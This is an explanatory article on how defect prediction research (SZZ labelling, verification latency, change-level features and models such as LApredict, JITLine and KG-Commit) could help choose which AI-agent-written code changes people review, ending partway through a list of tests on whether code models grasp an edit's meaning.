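# Deciding which AI-written code humans should review: what defect prediction research can and cannot offer

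## Why humans cannot review every change, and what defect prediction is

Defect prediction is a branch of software engineering research that uses records of past faults to estimate which parts of a program are likely to contain a bug. Researchers have worked on it for more than two decades, mostly to tell testers and reviewers where to look first. AI coding agents (programs built on language models that write and submit code with little supervision) now produce code faster than people can read it, so somebody has to decide which of it a human reviews. Ranking code by how likely it is to contain bugs is one obvious way to choose. There is a lot of evidence on how well such rankings work, but nearly all of it comes from code that people wrote.

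### How code gets from its author to users

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that holds every version of every file. Authors, human or AI, normally edit a copy of the code and then submit their edits as one unit, called a change, with a short description. A change is called a commit in Git, a pull request on GitHub (which can bundle several commits), and a diff at Meta, the company that owns Facebook.

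Before a change joins the shared code, it usually goes through automated tests and code review. A test suite is a collection of small programs that automatically run the software on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. It catches the faults that somebody thought to write a test for. In code review, a person other than the author reads the change and then comments, asks for revisions or approves it. Once approved, the change is merged, which means it becomes part of the shared code. Engineers at Meta say that it "lands". If the change later turns out to be faulty, the team can undo it, which is called a revert. Teams revert changes for other reasons too, but faults are a common enough reason that researchers often use reverts as a rough sign of quality.

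Code review does more than catch bugs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers also improve readability and suggest other designs, and that programmers keep to higher standards because they know a colleague will look at their code. Ranking changes by bug risk can only help with the part of review that concerns bugs.

### More code, and not enough readers

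Over one year at Meta, lines of code per human-landed diff (a change that a person merged) rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of that growth to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as many lines as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

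*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software company, using its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within twelve months. The company reached the target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work.

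The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals, where the reviewer approves without commenting, stayed near 50%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

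These shares understate the shift because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in a later period of the same length. The number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reading in total, but the number without one rose from about 61 to about 245.

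He and colleagues checked whether a lot of broken code was slipping through and found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is reassuring but weak evidence, for reasons the researchers give themselves. A growing volume of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and the AI label may have gone to safer changes. Counting reverts also misses production incidents (failures that affect users of the running software), bugs that nobody has reverted, and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

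That company was also unusual because it had a public target and no cap on spending for AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, covers many more companies. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools with firms that adopted later or never. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, meaning tasks marked as resolved in a firm's tracking system, did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise above 12%. Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, which takes longer, with more changes needing revision and more comments from reviewers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to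 final outputs?* describes a study with a similar pattern, in which developers with AI write much more code but do not release correspondingly more new software.

Chen and Stratton's November update to their paper covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, and finds larger effects than the earlier version. The software blogger Woodruff (2026) gives the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*: 44% more lines, 35.7% more pull requests, and 56.1% more time between submitting a change and getting approval. Resolved tasks rose by 13.7%, a borderline result, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams under this kind of pressure start approving changes without really checking them, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper.

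Review got thinner at the company that He and colleagues studied, and slower but more thorough at the typical firm in the Jellyfish data. The findings are compatible, because a team that is short of reviewers must either let changes wait longer or give each one less attention. A company that counts merged pull requests has a strong reason to give each one less attention. The Jellyfish firms, as Woodruff points out, pay for engineering analytics and are presumably more disciplined than most. They also moved people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Firms can only shift so much labour this way, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A new hire adds little review capacity until they have learned the code.

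It is less clear how much of the thinning is due to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for pull requests with it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both groups, and by June 2026 were at 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI and 46% on the rest. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among 669 developers whose repositories had taken up agents. The same happened in a control group of repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. In both datasets, the shortage of attention extends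 to code that people wrote.

Developers themselves report this shortage. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, summarises a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, which publishes for that audience. In the survey, 45% of respondents name review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. This result calls for some caution because CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The more useful finding is that 68% say reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

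### Choosing what to read

Suppose that N changes arrive in a week and a team has time to read k of them properly. The number of bugs that the reviewers catch is then, on average,

bugs caught = q × (number of defective changes among the k),

where q is the chance that a reviewer who reads a defective change spots the fault. The team cannot do much about q in the short run. It can choose the k.

Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Let 1,000 changes arrive, 50 of them defective, with time to read 200 and q equal to one half. If the team picks its 200 at random, about 10 of them will be defective and the reviewers will catch 5. If a ranking puts 30 of the 50 defective changes into the top 200, the same reviewers with the same hours catch 15. That still leaves 35 bugs in the merged code: 20 in changes that nobody read, and 15 in changes that somebody read without seeing the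 problem. A better ranking can only reduce the 20. (Counting changes is also a simplification, since a change of 2,000 lines takes far longer to read than one of 5.)

A team in this position can review everything, review nothing by hand, or review by risk.

Reviewing everything is still the stated norm. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents say that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But this policy does not give reviewers more time. In the example, reading all 1,000 changes instead of the top 200 leaves a fifth of the time for each, so q drops. Hurried reading of everything would find more faults than careful reading of the top 200 only if the hurried reviewer still spotted more than 30% of the faults. That could be true for short, simple changes, but it is less plausible for large ones. Already, 58% of the survey's respondents say that they understand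 the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail.

If humans review no changes, k is zero and test suites and AI reviewers do all the checking. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that coding agents have become capable enough to replace human reviewers. Humans would then spend no time reading changes, but they also wouldn't be there to catch problems that the automated checks miss.

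Reviewing by risk means scoring each change by how likely it is to cause a defect or an incident, and having people review the changes with high scores. Meta already uses such a system to merge some low-risk changes without human review. He et al. also advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Few individual developers work this way yet. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to prioritise between pull requests.

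Another option is to reduce N. The programmer Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, a software project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. This suits a volunteer project that gets too many contributions from strangers, but it is harder to justify in a company whose management has asked for twice as many pull requests.

### From risky modules to risky changes

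Reviewing changes by risk is worthwhile only if defects cluster, because if every change were equally likely to be faulty, no ranking would beat a random order. An early and often repeated finding of defect prediction research is that a small share of a system's files tends to hold most of its known defects.

The early models tried to find those files, or the larger groups of files that programmers call modules. One approach was to measure the code itself, on the theory that long and complicated code has more bugs. *Predicting fault incidence using software change history* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 2000) compared these measurements with the history of changes to each module. Its models used only what was known about a very large, long-lived software system on 31 March 1994 to predict how many faults would appear in each module over the next two years. The change history was more useful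 than the code measurements. Once a model included the number of times programmers had changed a module, adding the module's length in lines did not help. Graves and colleagues concluded that many measures of code complexity would not help either.

A warning about a whole module is hard to act on, though, because the module can be thousands of lines long, and many people may have edited it for many reasons by the time a model flags it. In 2000, Audris Mockus and David Weiss moved the prediction from modules to edits, with a model for the software of the 5ESS, a telephone network switch. They estimated the probability that carrying out a request to modify the system would introduce a defect. Each request could contain several smaller requests, each with several changes. (Mockus also co-wrote the 2026 paper on Meta's system.) Later researchers made predictions for single changes. In 2008, Kim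 and colleagues classified changes as buggy or clean from the names in the added and deleted code and the words in the author's description.

Most researchers now build on the version of defect prediction in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei and colleagues, 2013). "Just-in-time" means that the model scores each change when its author submits it. Kamei and colleagues argue for this timing with an example of two developers, Alice and Bob. If Bob gets a warning as soon as he checks in a risky change, he can go back over his reasoning and fix the fault while the change is fresh in his mind. A warning about the whole file months later may go to Alice, who has to work out which change introduced the fault and what that change was for.

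Just-in-time prediction also fits the allocation problem, because a reviewer's queue consists of changes and the decision about each one comes before the merge. The 2013 study scored rankings by the inspection effort they require, and it described each change with a few numbers measuring its size, its spread across the system, the history of the files it touches, and its author's experience. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) describes those four kinds of measure as standard today, although many newer models apply neural networks directly to the text of the change. Both kinds of model learn from past changes labeled buggy or clean, but few programmers record which of their changes caused a bug.

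## How past defects are traced to the changes that caused them

Researchers therefore infer the labels from bug fixes, which programmers do record. Each fix is itself a change, with a date, a description and an exact list of altered lines. Most datasets for just-in-time defect prediction start from these fixes and work backwards with an algorithm called SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005.

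### SZZ on a small example

An online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. On 1 March a programmer called Carla writes the line that applies this rule:

`if total > 50: shipping = 0`

Carla should have written `>= 50`. On 10 June a customer with an order of exactly 50 euros complains, and the shop opens bug report 412. Two days later her colleague Deniz corrects the line and describes the change as "Fix bug 412: free shipping at exactly 50".

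SZZ traces Deniz's fix to Carla's mistake in three steps. First, it finds fixes by searching the descriptions of changes for bug report numbers and words like "bug" and "fix". As Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019) explain in *Issues with SZZ*, the original version also checks the bug report, for instance whether anyone marked it as fixed and whether the person responsible for it made the change. Next, SZZ looks up which change last wrote each line that the fix deleted or altered. Git's `git blame` command shows this. Here, the only altered line came from Carla's change. Finally, SZZ drops most candidates that came after the bug report, since they can hardly have caused a bug that already existed. Carla's change came before the report, so SZZ labels it "defective". It counts a change as clean if no fix leads back to it.

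SZZ assumes that the lines a fix alters are the lines that caused the bug. Suppose that in May a third programmer had renamed `total` to `order_total` throughout the program. This is refactoring, which changes how the code reads but not what it does. The renaming would be the last change to the faulty line before the fix, so SZZ would label it defective instead of Carla's change. Or suppose that Deniz also corrected a spelling mistake in the page footer while fixing the shipping rule. Deniz's change would then be "tangled", meaning that it mixes the fix with unrelated edits, and SZZ would also label the change that added the footer as defective.

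Some fixes can't be traced because they only add lines, so there is no old line to look up with `git blame`. For example, if the shop accepts orders for a negative number of items, the fix is to add a line that rejects them. The search for fixes can also wrongly include a commit such as "Fix indentation" and miss a real bug fix such as "Correct the shipping threshold".

### How often the labels are wrong

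The Linux kernel provides an unusually good test of SZZ because, since October 2013, its developers have regularly named the change that caused a defect in the description of the fix, after the word "Fixes:". Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, collected 76,046 of these pairs of fixes and causes and ran six versions of SZZ on them. They measured precision, the share of changes identified by SZZ that had really caused a defect, and recall, the share of defect-causing changes that SZZ found. Both were between 0.40 and 0.60 for every version.

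About 17.5% of the Linux fixes only added lines. More than 13% of the changes that caused defects had no file in common with their fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files used but forgot to adjust the calculation in one of them. The fix was made in that file, whose history does not contain the mistake.

The Linux test also skips SZZ's first step, finding the bug fixes, because the "Fixes:" line already identifies them. Herbold and colleagues checked that step by hand in 38 Apache Software Foundation projects. Only about half of the changes that SZZ identified as bug fixes really fixed a bug, and SZZ missed about a fifth of the real fixes. Much of this error came from mislabelled bug reports. For every 100 reports that correctly described a bug, another 74 were filed as bugs but were really requests for improvements or something else. If the Linux and Apache error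 rates held in the same project, only about a quarter of the changes labelled defective would actually have introduced a bug.

Refactoring is also common enough to matter. Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, found it in 41.3% of changes. They wrote a tool that separates pure refactoring, and the edits it forces elsewhere, from edits that change what the program does. With it they corrected the labels of 355 changes in a widely used dataset. In one example they describe, an existing prediction model classed a change to nine files as defective, although all 20 lines added and 20 lines removed were refactoring.

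Researchers spent two decades refining SZZ to skip comments, formatting and refactoring, but its accuracy improved little. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) compares methods by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. On a sample of Linux fixes, the original 2005 algorithm scored 0.54 and the best method of 2025 scored 0.64. Risse and Böhme then gave a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, the fix and every earlier change to the files it touched, and asked which change had introduced the bug. This approach scored 0.81. The agent picks a few distinctive strings from the fix, searches the old changes for them and reads the matches. A better language model does not explain the gain, because using the same model in the 2025 method barely changed that method's score. Memorization does not explain it either,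 because a slightly more elaborate version of the agent also scored 0.81 on fixes published after the model's training data ended.

In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) dropped the list of candidates and let Claude Code search the whole repository. On 79 bugs in Java programs, it scored 0.771, against 0.33 to 0.50 for six rule-based versions of SZZ. It hardly used `git blame`. It usually read the descriptions of old changes and then opened the promising ones, so it could find the change that caused a bug even in a file that the fix never touched. Each search took 50 seconds and cost about 17 cents, or under 200 dollars for a thousand fixes.

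For 22 of the 79 bugs, at least one of the agent's three attempts disagreed with the label supplied by the projects' developers. Kondo and colleagues checked these by hand. The agent was wrong in six cases, the developers were wrong in seven, and the other nine had no single right answer. In four of those nine, an early change contained a fault that did no harm until a later change began to use the code differently, so either change could count as the cause. The choice matters for allocating review because someone reviewing the early change could have seen the fault in it, while someone reviewing the later one would have had to know about code outside that change.

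After the researchers corrected the labels they could confirm were wrong and dropped the doubtful cases, the agent scored 0.938. This score is slightly too high, because they rechecked only the bugs on which the agent and the developers disagreed, which left any mistake that both made in the labels. Even so, tracing a known fix back to the change that caused the bug no longer looks like the main obstacle to good labels.

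### How much bad labels matter

Herbold and colleagues found that wrong labels had no significant effect in the training data but could badly distort the results when they were in the test data. In their example, 25 of 100 pieces of code are defective, but the labelling method marks 50 as defective. A useless model that calls everything defective would then seem to be right half the time, when it is right a quarter of the time. The results of Niu and colleagues fit the finding about training data fairly well. Of the six prediction models they tested, four did about as well with the old labels as with the corrected ones, and two did better with the corrected ones.

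Security bugs are harder to label because public records of a vulnerability often lack a link to its fix, and the description of the fix may not mention security. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, ran three automatic methods for finding these fixes on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A cautious rule-based method and one that uses a language model had only 16 fixes in common. The first returned another 113, and the second another 145. A looser search for security-related words returned 1,086.

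Tran and colleagues then combined different ways of finding fixes with different ways of tracing them, trained six models on the resulting datasets, and tested them all on the same carefully checked examples. For ranking changes by risk, the most reliable labels came from fixes people had identified, traced with a version of SZZ that follows each line back to its earliest form. (Vulnerabilities often date from the first version of the code.) The cautious automatic method found fixes about as well as people did, and ordinary SZZ was competitive with tracing by hand. A team with limited time for labelling should therefore spend it on the examples it uses to test the ranking.

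### Reverts and links made by hand

A revert identifies the change it undoes, so no tracing is needed. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used reverts to build a dataset from 22 large C and C++ projects, to test whether language models really read the code in a change. The researchers started with reverted changes that were confined to a single function (a named block of code that does one job). Not every revert points to a bug, so they had GPT-4o, a language model, read the evidence three times and kept a change only if all three answers pointed to a defect. This left 3,164 of the 6,257 candidates.

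For the clean examples, the researchers looked at up to five later changes to the same function and discarded any candidate whose later changes included words such as "revert" or "fix bug". After another round of three votes, 10,268 remained. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the defective examples by hand and found 92 correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. They report that earlier studies found between 14% and 50% of the labels in such datasets to be wrong.

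Relying on reverts leaves out most bug fixes, since reverts made up only about 13% of the bug-fixing activity in those projects, even before the filters. Reverts probably also over-represent bugs that show up quickly, because a change is harder to undo once other people have built on it. ReDef's ratio of roughly three clean changes to one defective change reflects how the researchers collected the data, not the base rate, which is the real share of changes that are defective. A model trained on ReDef may therefore rank changes sensibly but give probabilities that are far too high.

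Companies with many users can also get labels from production incidents. Engineers investigate each incident and link its report to the change that caused it. These labels cover the most harmful failures, but there are few of them, and they leave out bugs that caused only minor trouble. Links made by hand can also be mistaken, as the seven wrong labels in Kondo and colleagues' sample show.

### Bugs that nobody has found yet

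These methods work only after someone has noticed the bug. Until then, the change that caused it looks the same as a clean one. Researchers call this delay verification latency. Because of it, anyone training a model on recent changes has to decide how long a change must go without a recorded bug before it counts as clean.

Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, used SZZ to find the changes that introduced bugs in ten open-source projects, then measured the delay before each bug was discovered. The median delay ranged from 15 days in one project to 416.5 in another, and the longest was 4,210 days, about eleven and a half years. In Tomcat, a program for running websites, a quarter of the bugs went undetected for more than 871 days. These figures cover only the bugs that somebody eventually found, so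 the true delays must be longer.

Cabral and colleagues chose a waiting time of 90 days. In eight of the ten projects the median delay was below or close to that, so about half of the defective changes would get the right label in time. Waiting longer would label more of them correctly, but the examples would be older, and what makes a change risky can shift within a year.

*IRJIT* (2022) describes how a change then gets its label. If someone traces a bug to the change within the waiting time, it immediately becomes a defective example. Otherwise, it becomes a clean example when the time runs out. If someone traces a bug to it later, the label changes to defective, but by then the model has learned from the wrong label. This would have happened with Carla's change. Its 90 days ran out on 30 May and the fix came on 12 June, so for 13 days a model would have used it as an example of safe code.

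In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) measured how undiscovered bugs affect defect prediction in 19 Apache projects. They predicted faults in classes, which in Java are roughly files, and trained each model twice, once with the labels available at the time and once with the labels as they stood years later. The hidden bugs lowered recall in all 15 kinds of model and left precision about the same. The lower recall makes sense, because a model trained on faulty code marked as clean will flag less code. Dropping the "clean" examples from the latest release, where there had been the least time to find bugs, raised recall by about 30%. Dropping much more made the predictions worse, because the remaining data were scarce and old.

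### When the author is an AI

Training or testing a ranking on AI-written changes requires knowing which changes AI wrote. Coding agents often label their changes, either by using their own account or by adding a line to the description, but users can turn the label off. Even in projects that keep it, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the label can be lost when several commits are squashed into one, a common way of merging. Developers acknowledged the AI tool in some way in most of the 14,300 commits studied in *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), but in very few did they credit it with writing the code.

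The number of AI-written changes a researcher finds depends heavily on where they look. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. Searching for the tool's own account, as most adoption studies do, finds 3.3% of them. Searches of pull requests and commits also find different agents doing different work, with more new features in pull requests and more maintenance in commits, so a researcher who relies on one kind of search gets a small and skewed sample.

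It is hard to tell from a change alone whether an agent or a human wrote it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits and trained programs to distinguish agent commits from human ones. The best program was right about only a third of the commits it attributed to an agent. Some of its apparent errors may have been correct, because "human" in these data means only that the researchers found no trace of an agent. Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of its description. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code description was 73 words long, compared with 10 for the median human description.

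Those long descriptions could also make the labels less accurate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) applies the traditional method to agents' pull requests, identifying fixes by words such as "fix", "fail", "resolve" and "broken" and then tracing them with SZZ. A 73-word description is much more likely than a 10-word one to contain one of these words by accident. The study reports a lower share of bug-introducing commits for agents than for humans, and suggests that a decline over time may reflect better models. Verification latency could produce a decline by itself, because people have had the least time to find bugs in the newest changes.

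Labeling rejected pull requests as bad and merged ones as good would avoid this tracing, but many rejections show no clear failure by the agent. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests that agents had made to popular open-source projects, 353 rejected and 364 merged, with two people judging each one. Only 35.7% of the rejections showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the code did not work. Another 31.2% had to do with how the project was run, such as when the pull request duplicated another one or everyone had lost interest in it. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason, often because someone had closed the pull request without comment.

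Even if the agent was at fault in all those unexplained rejections, treating rejected pull requests as faulty would be wrong almost a third of the time. The error rate also differs between agents. Clear failures accounted for 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24% for Devin, whose pull requests were more often closed for process reasons. A model trained on rejections would therefore learn a good deal about the practices of particular projects.

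Merging is weak evidence that an agent's code is good. In 79.1% of merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues saw no feedback that led to revisions and no edits by a reviewer. Silent approvals, which were common at the company He and colleagues studied, may have been given without reading the code. In another 15.4% of merged pull requests, a reviewer had asked for revisions or edited the code, so some of the code counted as the agent's success is partly human work.

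Labels that come from bugs found after the merge avoid the reviewer's verdict, but they still depend on who was looking. The recorded defect rate of a group of changes is roughly

recorded rate = true rate × chance that someone finds and fixes the bug in time.

Suppose a shop has a payment system and a rarely used internal reporting tool, and 10% of the changes to each are faulty. If people find 80% of the payment bugs within the waiting time but only 20% of the reporting tool's bugs, the recorded rates are 8% and 2%. A model trained on these records would rate payment changes as four times as risky. This might be harmless for the shop, since a bug that nobody encounters does little damage. But it becomes a problem if the reporting tool later gets many users, or if the bug is a security hole that only an attacker would look for.

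Indirect evidence suggests that people differ a lot in what they find. The venture capital firm Pebblebed analyzed 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel and found that a bug went unnoticed for 2.1 years on average, but that a group of 117 reviewers caught bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else. Code that those reviewers never look at will therefore appear to have fewer bugs for longer.

AI-written changes that merge without human review are especially exposed to this effect, although review can either reduce or increase the number of recorded bugs. A reviewer who catches a bug before the merge keeps it out of the records, which makes reviewed code look safer. But people who have read the code are also more likely to recognise, report and fix a fault in it later. If the second effect is stronger, a ranking could reinforce itself, because changes with low scores would get no human review, few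 of their bugs would reach the records, and the next version of the model would score similar changes even lower. Random audits, in which people review some changes picked by chance, are one way to check for this.

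## What makes a change look risky to a model

Training a model on labeled past changes also requires a description of each change. The oldest kind is a short list of numbers called features, such as the number of lines added, which a program can calculate in a few milliseconds. Newer models also take the text of the code as input. For years, the evidence that this helped a lot was weak, even though the bugs are in the code.

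### The classic features

Most studies start from the features that Kamei and colleagues used in 2013. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) lists fourteen of them, in five families:

| Family | What the features measure | Why they might signal a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files before the change | Every new line is a chance to make a mistake, and long files are hard to understand |
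| Spread | Number of subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the edits fall across them | The author has to understand several parts of the program and how they fit together |
| History | How many people have edited the files, how often and how recently | Code that many people keep editing may contain assumptions the author doesn't know about |
| Experience | How many changes the author has made before, in total, recently and in this subsystem | Newcomers don't know the unwritten rules of the code |
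| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | The code has already proved easy to get wrong, and the fix may be incomplete |

The reasons in the last column are plausible guesses. A model doesn't depend on them, because a feature is useful if it correlated with defects in the past, whatever the reason.

Most of these features are simple counts. To measure how evenly the edits are spread, researchers use entropy:

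entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the changed lines that are in file i. If a change alters 40 lines in four files, ten in each, its entropy is 2. If 37 of the lines are in one file and the other three files have one each, the entropy is about 0.5. The second change is probably easier to check, because nearly all of it is in one place.

Some researchers add features from the code review, such as the number of reviewers and comments, which *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) lists. These features can help predict which changes will cause trouble later, but they can't help decide who should read a change, because they don't exist until somebody has read it. Experience is hard to measure for AI-written changes because it is unclear whose experience to count.

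Bludau and Pretschner also propose features based on the syntax tree, an outline of a program's structure in which an instruction inside a loop sits one level below the loop. They count the parts of the tree that a change adds or removes, and measure how deep the edits are. In theory, deep edits, such as one inside two loops and a condition, are more complex and so easier to get wrong. Such features were among the three most important in five of the six open-source projects studied. Together with some features of the development process, they raised F1 by 12% to 21% on average, depending on how the researchers split the data for testing.

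### From features to a score

Logistic regression is the simplest common way to turn features into a risk score. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, called a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the features and the b's are the coefficients. Training the model finds the coefficients that best fit the labels of past changes. Researchers usually take logarithms of the counts first, because a few enormous changes would otherwise dominate.

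Suppose that Deniz, from the online shop, fixes another bug by adding 127 lines across four files, and has changed those files seven times before. With some made-up coefficients, the calculation might be

z = −5 + 0.4 × log₂(lines added + 1) + 0.3 × log₂(files) + 0.5 × (1 for a bug fix) − 0.2 × log₂(author's earlier changes + 1)

= −5 + 2.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −1.7

This gives p = 1 / (1 + e^1.7), or about 15%. If the fix had needed only 15 lines, size would have contributed 1.6 to the sum instead of 2.8, and the risk would have been about 5%. The calculation does not depend on what the 127 lines do.

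Random forests and gradient boosting use the same features but can also capture how they interact. Both combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the change adds more than 50 lines and then whether its author has edited the file before. Trees can therefore learn that a large change is risky mainly when its author is new to the code. The regression above can't learn this, because it adds up each feature's contribution separately.

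### Models that take the code as input

DeepJIT (Hoang et al., 2019) uses one neural network for a change's description and another for its code, then combines their outputs into a score. CC2Vec (2020) added a third network that processes the added and deleted code separately, building up from lines to blocks to files, then compares the two. With this addition, AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.822 on Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, and from 0.751 to 0.809 on OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen defective change higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

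Both models looked much weaker a year later. Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn (2021), in *JITLine*, pointed out that CC2Vec had been trained on the changes in the test set, though without their labels. In practice, those changes would not exist yet when the model was trained. With them excluded from training, CC2Vec's F1 fell by 38.5% on OpenStack and 45.7% on Qt.

JITLine, proposed as an alternative to the deep models, is much simpler. It counts the words and symbols in the changed code, adds the classic features and gives everything to a random forest. According to *JITLine*, its F1 was at least 26% to 38% higher than theirs, and it ran 70 to 100 times faster. It can also rank the lines within a change, which could help a reviewer with a very long change.

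Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) that the published program for DeepJIT replaced the code in each changed file with the same label, "added_code removed_code", up to ten labels. The network for code could therefore learn little more than the number of files. When they put the real code back, as the original DeepJIT paper had described, the model performed worse, with AUC falling from 0.796 to 0.772 on Qt and from 0.745 to 0.715 on OpenStack.

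The researchers then collected 310,370 changes from six large open-source projects and tested each classic feature by itself. The number of lines added predicted defects best, so they built LApredict, a logistic regression on that number alone. A regression on one feature always ranks changes in order of that feature, so LApredict just sorts changes by how many lines they add. When trained on older changes and tested on newer ones, it had an average AUC of 0.725, ahead of both deep models and of a regression on all fourteen features. It was the best of the five models on four of the six projects. Training it took about a hundredth of a second, compared with about 15 minutes for each deep model.

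Some of its success may come from the labels. Zeng and colleagues used SZZ, which labels a change as buggy if a later fix modifies lines that the change added. A fix is more likely to touch a line from a change that added 1,000 lines than from one that added ten, so large changes will have more false labels as well as more real bugs.

Sorting by size also misses small mistakes. In Gerrit, a code review tool, for example, a programmer replaced a database request with a variable that was supposed to hold the same list but sometimes held only part of it. The mistake was in a single line, and developers took two years to find it.

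Later models have slightly outperformed LApredict. *CCRep* (2023) uses a neural network already trained on a large amount of code, and beat LApredict by 5.6% on average. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) and a version of *CCT5* (2023) combine a neural network with the classic features. Hesamolhokama and colleagues compared several generations of models on 78,206 changes from 11 Apache projects, taking the changes in the order they arrived and using only the labels available at the time. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

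| Model | Input | AUC in Zeng and colleagues | AUC in Hesamolhokama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Classic features | 0.673 | 0.716 |
| DeepJIT | Description and code | 0.707* | 0.720 |
| CC2Vec with DeepJIT | Description and code | 0.706* | – |
| LApredict | Lines added | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | Classic features | – | 0.774 |
| JITLine | Classic features and words in the code | – | 0.792 |
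| KG-Commit | History, structure and text of the project | – | 0.809 |

*With labels in place of the code in DeepJIT, since that version did better.

The two columns use different data, so comparisons between them mean little. In the newer study, a random forest trained on the classic features beats LApredict, and adding words from the code, as JITLine does, improves the results slightly.

Hesamolhokama and colleagues' model, KG-Commit, also uses information from outside the change. In their example, a programmer moves a file to another folder. Nothing inside the change is wrong, but the program no longer builds because another file still refers to the old location. KG-Commit keeps a map of how the files depend on each other. Adding features from this map raised its macro-F1 (the average of F1 for defective changes and F1 for clean ones) from 0.681 to 0.704.

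### Whether code models use the meaning of an edit

A model can take code as input and still make little use of what the code does. Nam and colleagues tested this with ReDef, their dataset built from reverted changes. A programmer might add a check, replacing `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);`, so that the program doesn't crash when the value `p` is missing. The reverse edit removes the check and brings the crash back, although it involves the same two lines of code. A model that uses the meaning of an edit should give the reverse edit a higher risk score.

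Nam and colleagues ran the test on CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion, after training both on ReDef. They distorted the changes in four ways:

- swapping the versions of the code from before and after the edit
- reversing the tags that mark lines as added or deleted
- swapping the blocks of added and deleted lines
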